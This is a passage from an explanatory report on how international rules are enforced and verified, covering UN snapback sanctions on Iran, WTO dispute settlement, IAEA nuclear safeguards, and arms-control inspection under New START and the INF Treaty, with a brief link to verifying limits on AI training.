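Governments that wanted to enforce the sanctions now had a legal basis. The European Union restored its own measures within two days, including a ban on Iranian crude oil, and Turkey froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reported that the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, promised in November 2026 to keep implementing the sanctions. Other governments could cite the Russian and Chinese argument for not enforcing them. In an editorial by the government broadcaster VOA, American officials accuse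 Russia of breaching one of the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. No UN body can examine the charge because the committee is paralysed.

Any effect of snapback on trade is hard to find. The UN resolutions restrict arms, missile technology, nuclear goods and the finances of listed people and companies, but they don't prohibit buying Iranian oil. China, by far the largest buyer, continued to buy it. The Iranian currency fell to a record low at the end of September 2025, though Iran had fought a war that June and was already under severe American sanctions. From February 2026 a second war and an American blockade of Iranian ports disrupted trade far more than the UN measures could have, so the effect of snapback can't be isolated in later figures either.

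Iran still maintains that resolution 2231 has expired. On 2 December 2026, fourteen months after the expiry date it claims, it protested against another report on the resolution by the secretary-general, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The WTO's founders used the same idea much more thoroughly. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel could rule on a complaint, but its report became binding only if every government agreed, including the loser. Even so, Robert Hudec found in *Enforcing International Trade Law* (1993) that complainants with a valid claim got at least partial satisfaction in about nine of ten cases up to 1989. The record worsened during the 1980s, when the United States and the European Community each blocked rulings they disliked. The American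 government also began to judge foreign trade practices for itself and retaliate under its own law. Other governments accepted automatic rulings in 1994 partly because they hoped to restrain the United States.

Since 1995, a complaint at the WTO has begun with up to 60 days of talks between the two governments. The complainant can then ask for a panel, and if it asks again at a second meeting, it gets one unless every member objects. If the parties can't agree on who should sit on the panel, either can ask the director-general to choose. The members adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. Rejecting a report would require the agreement of the government that won, and the members have never done it.

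Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. Its reports also take effect by reverse consensus. The loser then gets a "reasonable period" to change its policy, normally no more than fifteen months. If it doesn't, the complainant may ask to raise tariffs against it, and the members must allow this unless they all agree to refuse. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the complainant is losing.

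Governments have complied with most rulings, though often late. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared retaliation aimed at products from politically important American states, and Bush lifted the tariffs in early December. The European Union held out much longer over its ban on beef treated with growth hormones. It lost the case in 1998, accepted American and Canadian retaliation the next year, and did not settle with the United States until 2009.

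The WTO's penalties are too weak to explain this record. They cover only future harm, so a government can break the rules, lose the case and stop just before the penalty begins. Bush's steel tariffs, for example, lasted about twenty months, and the United States paid nothing to the countries they had hurt. In the numerical example used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, δ = 0.9), three periods of cheating followed by permanent compliance are worth 35.4, compared with 30 for complying throughout. Governments also have other reasons to comply: they worry that others will copy their violations, and their exporters want foreign markets to stay open.

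### An appeal to nobody

WTO rules make rulings automatic but leave the appointment of appeal judges to ordinary consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States began to use this power seriously in 2016, when the Obama administration refused a second term to a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, which left the Appellate Body unable to hear new cases. The last judge's term ended in November 2020. The United States also insisted on capping the fees that the WTO could pay appeal judges in 2020 at 100,000 Swiss francs.

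American officials said that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments never agreed to, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent and ignored its 90-day deadline. They particularly resented its rulings against American methods of calculating anti-dumping duties. Other governments shared some of these complaints, and the body was missing its deadline. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. By 2025, 130 members backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had rejected it more than eighty times.

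With no judges to hear appeals, a losing government can veto a panel report by appealing it, because members can't adopt the report until the appeal is complete. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it first, in December 2019, in a dispute with India over steel duties. India and Indonesia followed, and even the European Union did it in 2020, in a case Russia brought. Members still adopt reports that nobody appeals, but they file fewer complaints, down from nearly forty in 2018 to no more than ten in any year from 2020 to 2024. The pandemic probably accounts for part of the early fall.

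In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise in advance to send appeals in their disputes with each other to three arbitrators, chosen from a standing pool of ten, and to accept the ruling as final. Japan, Australia, Mexico and Malaysia also belong, and Britain's entry in June 2025 brought the membership to 57, counting the European Union and its 27 states separately. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea had not joined by then.

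The arrangement had produced only two awards by mid-2025. One concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In the other, the European Union challenged Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in foreign courts. The European Union lost most of its case before the panel, but the arbitrators largely reversed that ruling in July 2025. So China has submitted to binding appeals against another major economy, at least over patents. The arrangement doesn't bind countries that stay out of it, so the European Union changed its own law in 2021 to let it retaliate when such a country blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

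### Where an automatic rule can still be stopped

In both institutions, the drafters let penalties take effect unless states agreed to stop them, but still required agreement to staff the bodies that apply them. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they blocked the appointment of a chair for the committee and experts for the panel. The United States could not get a ruling rejected without the winner's consent, so it blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals court. All three states also denied that the rules applied. When WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review a decision about national security. It then also appealed to the court, which had no judges to hear the case.

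| How the penalty can fail | Iran sanctions | WTO rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody triggers it | The E3 waited six years | The injured government has to bring the case itself |
| Others deny that the trigger was valid | Nearly everyone in 2020; Russia, China and Iran in 2025 | The United States says security tariffs are beyond review |
| An earlier stage never finishes | Russia says the dispute procedure had to come first | Appeals wait for judges who don't exist |
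| The rule expires | Snapback would have lapsed in October 2025 | No expiry date |
| Posts stay empty | No chair in 2026 and no experts | No appeal judges since 2020 |
| Money is withheld | Not the obstacle so far | The United States secured a limit on judges' fees in 2020 |
| Governments don't apply it | Russia and China treat the sanctions as void | Retaliation is optional and can hurt the state that uses it |

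Better drafting could close several of these gaps. WTO panels have kept working because the director-general can fill their seats when the parties cannot agree on who should serve. The same treaty could have kept appeal judges in office until members chose successors, or made a panel report final if nobody heard the appeal within a fixed time. Resolution 2231 could have appointed the experts in advance and named the official who decides whether a notification is valid.

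It is less certain that the great powers would have signed such texts, or stayed once the rules began to work against them. The WTO's founding agreement allows majority votes when consensus fails, and in 2017 Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former head of its legal division, suggested appointing Appellate Body members by vote. Members never tried it. Many doubted that voting on these appointments was legal and feared that the United States would leave the WTO.

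The wording of a rule can't do much about the decision to trigger a penalty. In 2011 the European Union adopted a rule under which a fine on a euro country with an excessive deficit would stand unless a large majority of governments voted it down within ten days. But the European Commission had to propose the fine first, and when Spain and Portugal qualified for one in 2016, it recommended a fine of zero.

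A rule that permits retaliation cannot make it worthwhile for the state that has to carry it out. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. They let it do this by suspending American copyrights and patents, because tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans. Antigua has never used this right, and the United States still has not complied with the ruling.

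## What inspectors and sensors can detect

Antigua knew what the United States was doing because American gambling law is public, but a state that breaks an arms treaty usually hides the breach. Inspectors have to find any significant breach early enough for the other side to respond. They also have to keep false accusations rare, or nobody will act on their warnings.

Catching violations early conflicts with avoiding false accusations. An inspector who treats every small discrepancy as a breach will catch more cheats but also accuse many more innocent operators. But waiting for certainty may leave other governments too little time to respond.

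### Counting nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five permanent members of the Security Council promises not to make nuclear weapons and to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, cameras, seals and inspections to check that none of the material goes into bombs. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and visited over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

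A government first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. The operators then keep accounts by adding what has arrived to the last count, subtracting what has left, and comparing the result with a new count. Accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero in a plant that handles liquids or powders, because some material sticks to the pipes and no instrument measures perfectly.

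Inspectors compare a nuclear plant's records with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, and take measurements and samples. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras so that they don't have to remeasure everything. They also have to allow for clever attempts to deceive them. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists possible tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

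If the figures don't add up, or if someone has broken a seal or turned inspectors away, the IAEA's staff ask for an explanation. They report what they find to the director general, who can take the matter to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has failed to comply, and no member has a veto. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that the safeguards documents give little detail on non-compliance, so the Board has to use its own judgment. It can then report the state to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

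The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For uranium, it counts only uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and "highly enriched" uranium is at least 20 per cent. The table combines the quantities with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
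|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unused | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A government with its workshops ready could turn stolen metal into bomb components about three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the theft. The IAEA's threshold quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. He estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which would be expensive for an agency already short of money.

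Measurement error sets another limit. In the 2001 glossary the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss where it wants a high probability, and 20 per cent where it accepts a low one. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645σ. To have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a real loss above that line, the loss must be at least

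1.645σ + 1.282σ ≈ 2.93σ

Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium would therefore require σ to be no more than 2.7 kilograms. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If its operators measure this flow to within 1 per cent, σ is 80 kilograms and the smallest loss that accounting alone can reliably detect is about 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities. More frequent counts, cameras and sensors on the pipes all help. But in 2003 Japanese officials announced that a small plant at Tokai had a shortfall of 206 kilograms after 25 years of operation. They later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, and nobody produced evidence of theft.

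If inspectors tested 1,000 accounts with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and only one operator was stealing, they would expect about 50 false alarms and at most one real one. An alarm alone would not justify an accusation, so inspectors investigate, which takes more time.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Before the Israeli attack of June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that Iran could make up to ten bombs from this uranium, but that this doesn't mean it has any.

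The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 because of the bombing, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. IAEA (2025) reports that the agency reminded Iran on 30 July that it aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so a check was already overdue. In its report of 13 November 2026, nearly seventeen months after the attack began, the agency still could not verify Iran's stock of this uranium. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

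He did not accuse Iran of diverting anything. The stock may be under rubble, Iran may be hiding it from further air strikes, or some of it may have gone to a secret plant. The IAEA treats a refusal of access as a warning sign in itself, so in one sense the system worked within weeks. But the warning would be the same in all three cases. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites.

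Satellites have only partly made up for the loss of access. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The IAEA also saw activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites but could not confirm what it was for. In October Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants, but added that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would fit in a few dozen containers about the size of diving cylinders, so a few lorries could move it.

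A satellite operator also has to know where to look. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. Iran has never disclosed the plant's precise location, according to a joint Western statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power station at Karun. In the latest quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power station (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so it is much less worrying than the missing stock.

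The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, more than thirteen months after the check was due. The IAEA estimates that a prepared government could have made bomb components from such uranium in a few weeks. Those estimates assume working factories and tested methods. The strikes probably destroyed some of the equipment Iran would need, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that from a satellite photograph. If inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again and decide whether any shortfall is due to bomb damage or theft.

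### What Iraq hid in 1991

IAEA inspectors had counted Iran's enriched uranium before it became a problem, but they had never counted the plants and material in Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found nothing wrong.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found a nuclear programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the IAEA had not been inspecting. Iraq had tried several methods of enriching uranium, one of which used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts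 away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had paid little attention to whether it was complete. In practice, it had concentrated on declared plants, although it now says that its ordinary agreements give it the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash plan to make one nuclear bomb with highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. The plan would have exploited the gap between inspections, so even declared material was less safe than it had seemed. Bombing interrupted the work in January 1991, and inspectors did not learn of the plan until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

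The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, and argue that they changed inspectors' whole approach to verification.

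New laboratory methods produced results even before the protocol existed. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but IAEA analysts examined samples from its laboratory and concluded that it had done so several times. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. In 2004, soon after the protocol took effect in South Korea, the government there disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

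The protocol is voluntary, however, and the worst cases since 1991 have been in countries that were not applying it. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, Israel discovered and bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Western intelligence agencies exposed the Iranian plant at Fordow in 2009. Nobody has found a secret enrichment plant or reactor in a country that was applying the protocol at the time. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the protocol, because most of the roughly 140 states that have accepted it probably never wanted a bomb.

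### Missiles, explosions and germs

New START, the American–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year while the treaty operated, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with a unique number for each missile and bomber. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notices in all when these moved or changed status. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

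Inspectors visiting a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. Checking one missile per visit catches large violations fairly well. If a fraction f of missiles carry too many warheads, ten random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1−f)¹⁰. That is 40 per cent if one missile in twenty carries too many, 65 per cent if one in ten does, and 89 per cent if one in five does. Small violations are more likely to go undetected, but they matter less between two countries with more than a thousand deployed warheads each.

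Much of this checking worked because inspectors and satellites covered the same weapons. The treaty forbade each state from interfering with the other's satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. A missile in the wrong place would have contradicted the lists, and a cheating state could not know which base the inspectors would choose next. But negotiators had made counting easier partly by leaving out what was hard to count. The treaty didn't limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry many.

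The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its monitoring network is operating. Of the 321 planned stations, 241 are meant to detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 are meant to sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also meant to detect radioactive gas.

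In October 2006, more than twenty seismic stations in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although the network was little more than half built. The explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. To show that an explosion was nuclear, they also look for radioactive xenon. Two weeks after the test, a station in northern Canada detected some, and analysts used weather models to trace it back to North Korea.

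The network also detected the five later tests, but in 2009 it found no xenon, and in 2013 the gas took nearly eight weeks to reach its detectors. North Korea announced every test, so it wasn't trying to hide them. A government that wanted to hide a test could set it off in a large underground cavity, which can muffle the vibrations by a factor of up to about 70, making a thousand-tonne explosion look like one of about 14 tonnes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The organization that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, but the alleged test may have been too small for the network to identify. Once the treaty is in force, members will be able to request an inspection on the ground.

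The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

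In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant and said so in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet story plausible, and nobody could compel Moscow to let investigators in. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

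| Regime | What it checks | Main methods | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | Accounts, seals, cameras and visits | Undeclared plants, and small losses at large ones |
| New START, while it operated | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Data exchanges, notifications, satellites and up to 18 inspections a year | Small violations, and weapons the treaty didn't limit |
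| Test-ban network | Nuclear explosions | Seismic, sound and radiation sensors | Very small or muffled tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing routinely | Complaints to the Security Council | A programme of almost any size |

### Choosing what to count

Inspectors have done best with objects that are large, few, slow to build, and hard to use without leaving a physical trace. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, while it was under construction. Nuclear warheads have few of these qualities, so arms negotiators mostly counted the missiles that carry them. People who want to check limits on AI training must likewise choose what to count in place of the software.

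Even a large facility can go undetected if nobody recognizes what it is. American aircraft bombed Iraq's main calutron site in 1991 without knowing its purpose, because Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive such an old method. Technology can also make an activity harder to find. The American enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s covered many hectares and used as much electricity as a city. A modern centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might need only about 600 square metres, less than many supermarkets.

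Biological weapons are hard to detect in almost every respect. A tube of bacteria is enough to start production, so no quantity is too small to matter. The fermenters used to grow the bacteria can also make vaccines, so inspectors who find one still have to find out what its owner intends to do with it. Workers can also destroy the evidence within days.

Inspectors can sometimes uncover a secret weapons programme. In Iraq, UN inspectors worked out from import records that the country had bought about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. This took the inspectors four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and they had the legal right to go almost anywhere.

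## Why states refuse inspection, and what made them accept it

A government that is keeping its promises may still obstruct inspectors, because people who come to check one weapon can also learn where the others are and who guards them. Yet when Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after 1991, Western governments usually assumed that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their arms. Like war, arming is puzzling because rivals could settle without the expense. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Fear of secret cheating can't explain this spending by itself, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely allow this.

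### How much to show

In their model, one state (call it the host) could develop new weapons, and an inspecting state wants to prevent this. Each period goes as follows:

1. The inspecting state either acts at once, by attacking or building up its own forces, or offers the host a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer.
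3. If it accepts, it can still try to develop weapons secretly. An attempt may fail, but a success forces the inspecting state to offer more from then on.
4. The inspecting state may detect a failed attempt, and has a better chance of doing so if its inspectors are in the country.

Secret arming doesn't pay if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − c

Here c is the cost of an attempt, λ is its chance of success, and τ is the chance of detecting one that fails. W is the value of the future to the host once it has the new weapons, and V is its value after the host has been caught. S is what the two states save by avoiding war or an arms race, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward the host could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the host could gain.

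An inspection deal lasts only if the inspecting state also prefers to keep it. That state's inspectors may return with a better list of targets, which makes war more attractive. If the gain is large enough, the inspecting state will break the deal, and a host that foresees this will keep the inspectors out.

Suppose the dispute is worth 10, and an arms race now would leave the inspecting state with 5.5 and the host with 3.5. A secret attempt to arm lowers the host's payoff by 0.3 and has a one in five chance of success, after which the host's future is worth 7. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a deal needs a detection rate of about 21 per cent per period, but spies and satellites provide only 10 per cent. Inspectors could make up the difference. If each extra ten points of detection also shifts 0.1 from the host to the inspecting state in any later conflict, any rate between 24 and 73 per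 cent will support a deal. If each ten points shifts 0.3, the inspecting state needs at least 53 per cent and the host can't safely allow more than 31, so there is no deal. The required rate rises because an inspecting state that could profit from war wants more for staying at peace, which leaves less to reward the host.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing of military use, even a deal on a weapon that the inspected state could build quickly and that would decide any war. With perfect inspection, the inspecting state would see cheating on the first day and be no worse off than if it had never signed. But for such a weapon, inspection would have to be close to perfect, and no treaty has achieved that.

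The model predicts that rivals will sign an agreement without inspection when each can tell from outside whether the other is complying. When they cannot, they will accept inspectors who would learn little else; otherwise they will sign nothing. A ban on producing nuclear material should be easier to agree than a ban on assembling bombs, because enrichment plants are large and few, while assembly could happen at many military bases. Open societies should also find inspection less dangerous, because foreigners already know much of what an inspector would see.

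### Battleships, and some objections

Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought naval inspection unnecessary, because it would soon hear of any battleship under construction. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused because inspectors might discover how few war supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

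The British papers fit the theory well, but checking was less effective in these years than Coe and Vaynman suggest. The United States missed most Japanese breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty. From 1925 Germany secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, although Coe and Vaynman cite Allied inspections of Germany as proof that inspectors could verify limits on land and air forces.

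Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They found the conflict between transparency and security in all these races, though it may not have caused all the spending. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks scholars should first explain why adversaries negotiate at all. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used it to contain challenges to their dominance.

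Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it without paying for an arms race. But such a settlement is possible only if both sides agree on who would win the race, which their model assumes. A government that expects to outlast its rival, as Dulles apparently did in 1955, can have good reason to keep racing, whatever inspectors would see.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical. It also complains that the US government avoids acting on breaches to protect the negotiating process. This second objection is more damaging to the model, because in the model the inspecting state punishes any cheating it detects.

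### Forty years of Soviet refusal

After rejecting the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union refused nearly every American proposal for intrusive inspection on its soil until 1986. In 1955 it turned down President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan for mutual reconnaissance flights, and in 1957 it rejected a test ban with inspectors. Soviet officials called compulsory inspection espionage. According to Coe and Vaynman, a top secret American paper from 1963 concluded that Moscow mainly feared revealing targets. In 1959 Moscow did accept inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

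The two sides came closest to agreeing on inspections in early 1963. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures derived from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

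The United States was less eager for inspection than its public proposals suggested. A 1951 CIA report warned that freer inspection would expose more American secrets as well as more Soviet ones. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse. In 1964 the United States publicly proposed to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers under inspection, but its officials privately decided that Soviet inspection of some American plants would not be in the American interest.

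In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) froze missile launchers without inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The agreement limited silos and submarines instead of missiles because satellites could see the launchers but not reliably count the missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement, which they misdate to 1979, to satellites. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, so better pictures can explain only part of why the two sides agreed when they did. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large American lead, while by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States.

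### The INF Treaty

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe, because its crew could move it at night. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response while negotiating with the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the American missiles began to arrive, and returned in 1985.

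At first the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As an agreement came closer, American officials worried that Soviet inspectors with the same right would see stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended no inspections at all. Others called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to admit inspectors to missile factories, but the United States wanted to keep inspectors at the gate.

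Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, gave each side these rights:

| Inspection | Terms |
|---|---|
| Opening count | Visits to declared bases and support sites 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
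| Destruction | Inspectors watch the host destroy missiles and launchers |
| Closure | A visit within 60 days of a base's scheduled closure |
| Short notice | 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five years |
| Factory gate | Up to 30 inspectors outside one plant for up to 13 years |

For a short-notice visit, up to ten inspectors named a site, and the host had to get them there within nine hours. Each side could make 185 such visits over 13 years, but only to sites on an agreed list. If the Soviet Union hid missiles elsewhere, the United States would have to find them by satellite or espionage. American officials accepted that they might miss some violations. The risk was tolerable because a few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the thousands of long-range warheads that the treaty did not cover.

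The most difficult site was the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. It had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with an identical first stage. Opening each container would have let inspectors tell the two apart, but it would also have shown them too much about the SS-25. American engineers built an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that measured the second stage through the container wall. Russian officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. At missile bases, inspectors could use radiation detectors outside a container to distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one.

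By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each side could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before destroying a missile, so inspectors never had to look inside a warhead. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although an American team stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

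### Why Moscow changed its mind

New leadership best explains why the Soviet Union began to accept inspection. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in August 1986 his Politburo argued about whether to allow inspection of conventional forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him. The next month the Soviet Union accepted a European agreement that allowed inspection of military exercises, and in October it agreed in principle to intrusive inspection of missiles. Gorbachev may also have welcomed inspectors as a check on his own military industry.

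Coe and Vaynman say that Soviet leaders reassessed the danger and found it mild. The records support this but also show a weakness in the theory. Soviet secrets were much the same as in 1983, but the people judging the danger had changed a great deal, so an observer in 1984 could hardly have predicted the deal without knowing who would be in charge two years later.

Economic strain probably made Moscow more eager for a treaty. The CIA put Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of national output in 1978, and independent scholars put it at 15 to 17 per cent in the late 1980s. But the Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades while refusing inspectors, and destroying missiles it had already built would save little.

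Banning whole classes of missile made checking easier, since a single missile in the wrong place would prove a breach. This helps explain why the United States could settle for less inspection than it had first demanded. It can't explain why Moscow first accepted inspection, because in October 1986 the two sides still planned to keep 100 warheads each on these missiles, and they did not agree on a complete ban until July 1987.

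### Spies among the inspectors

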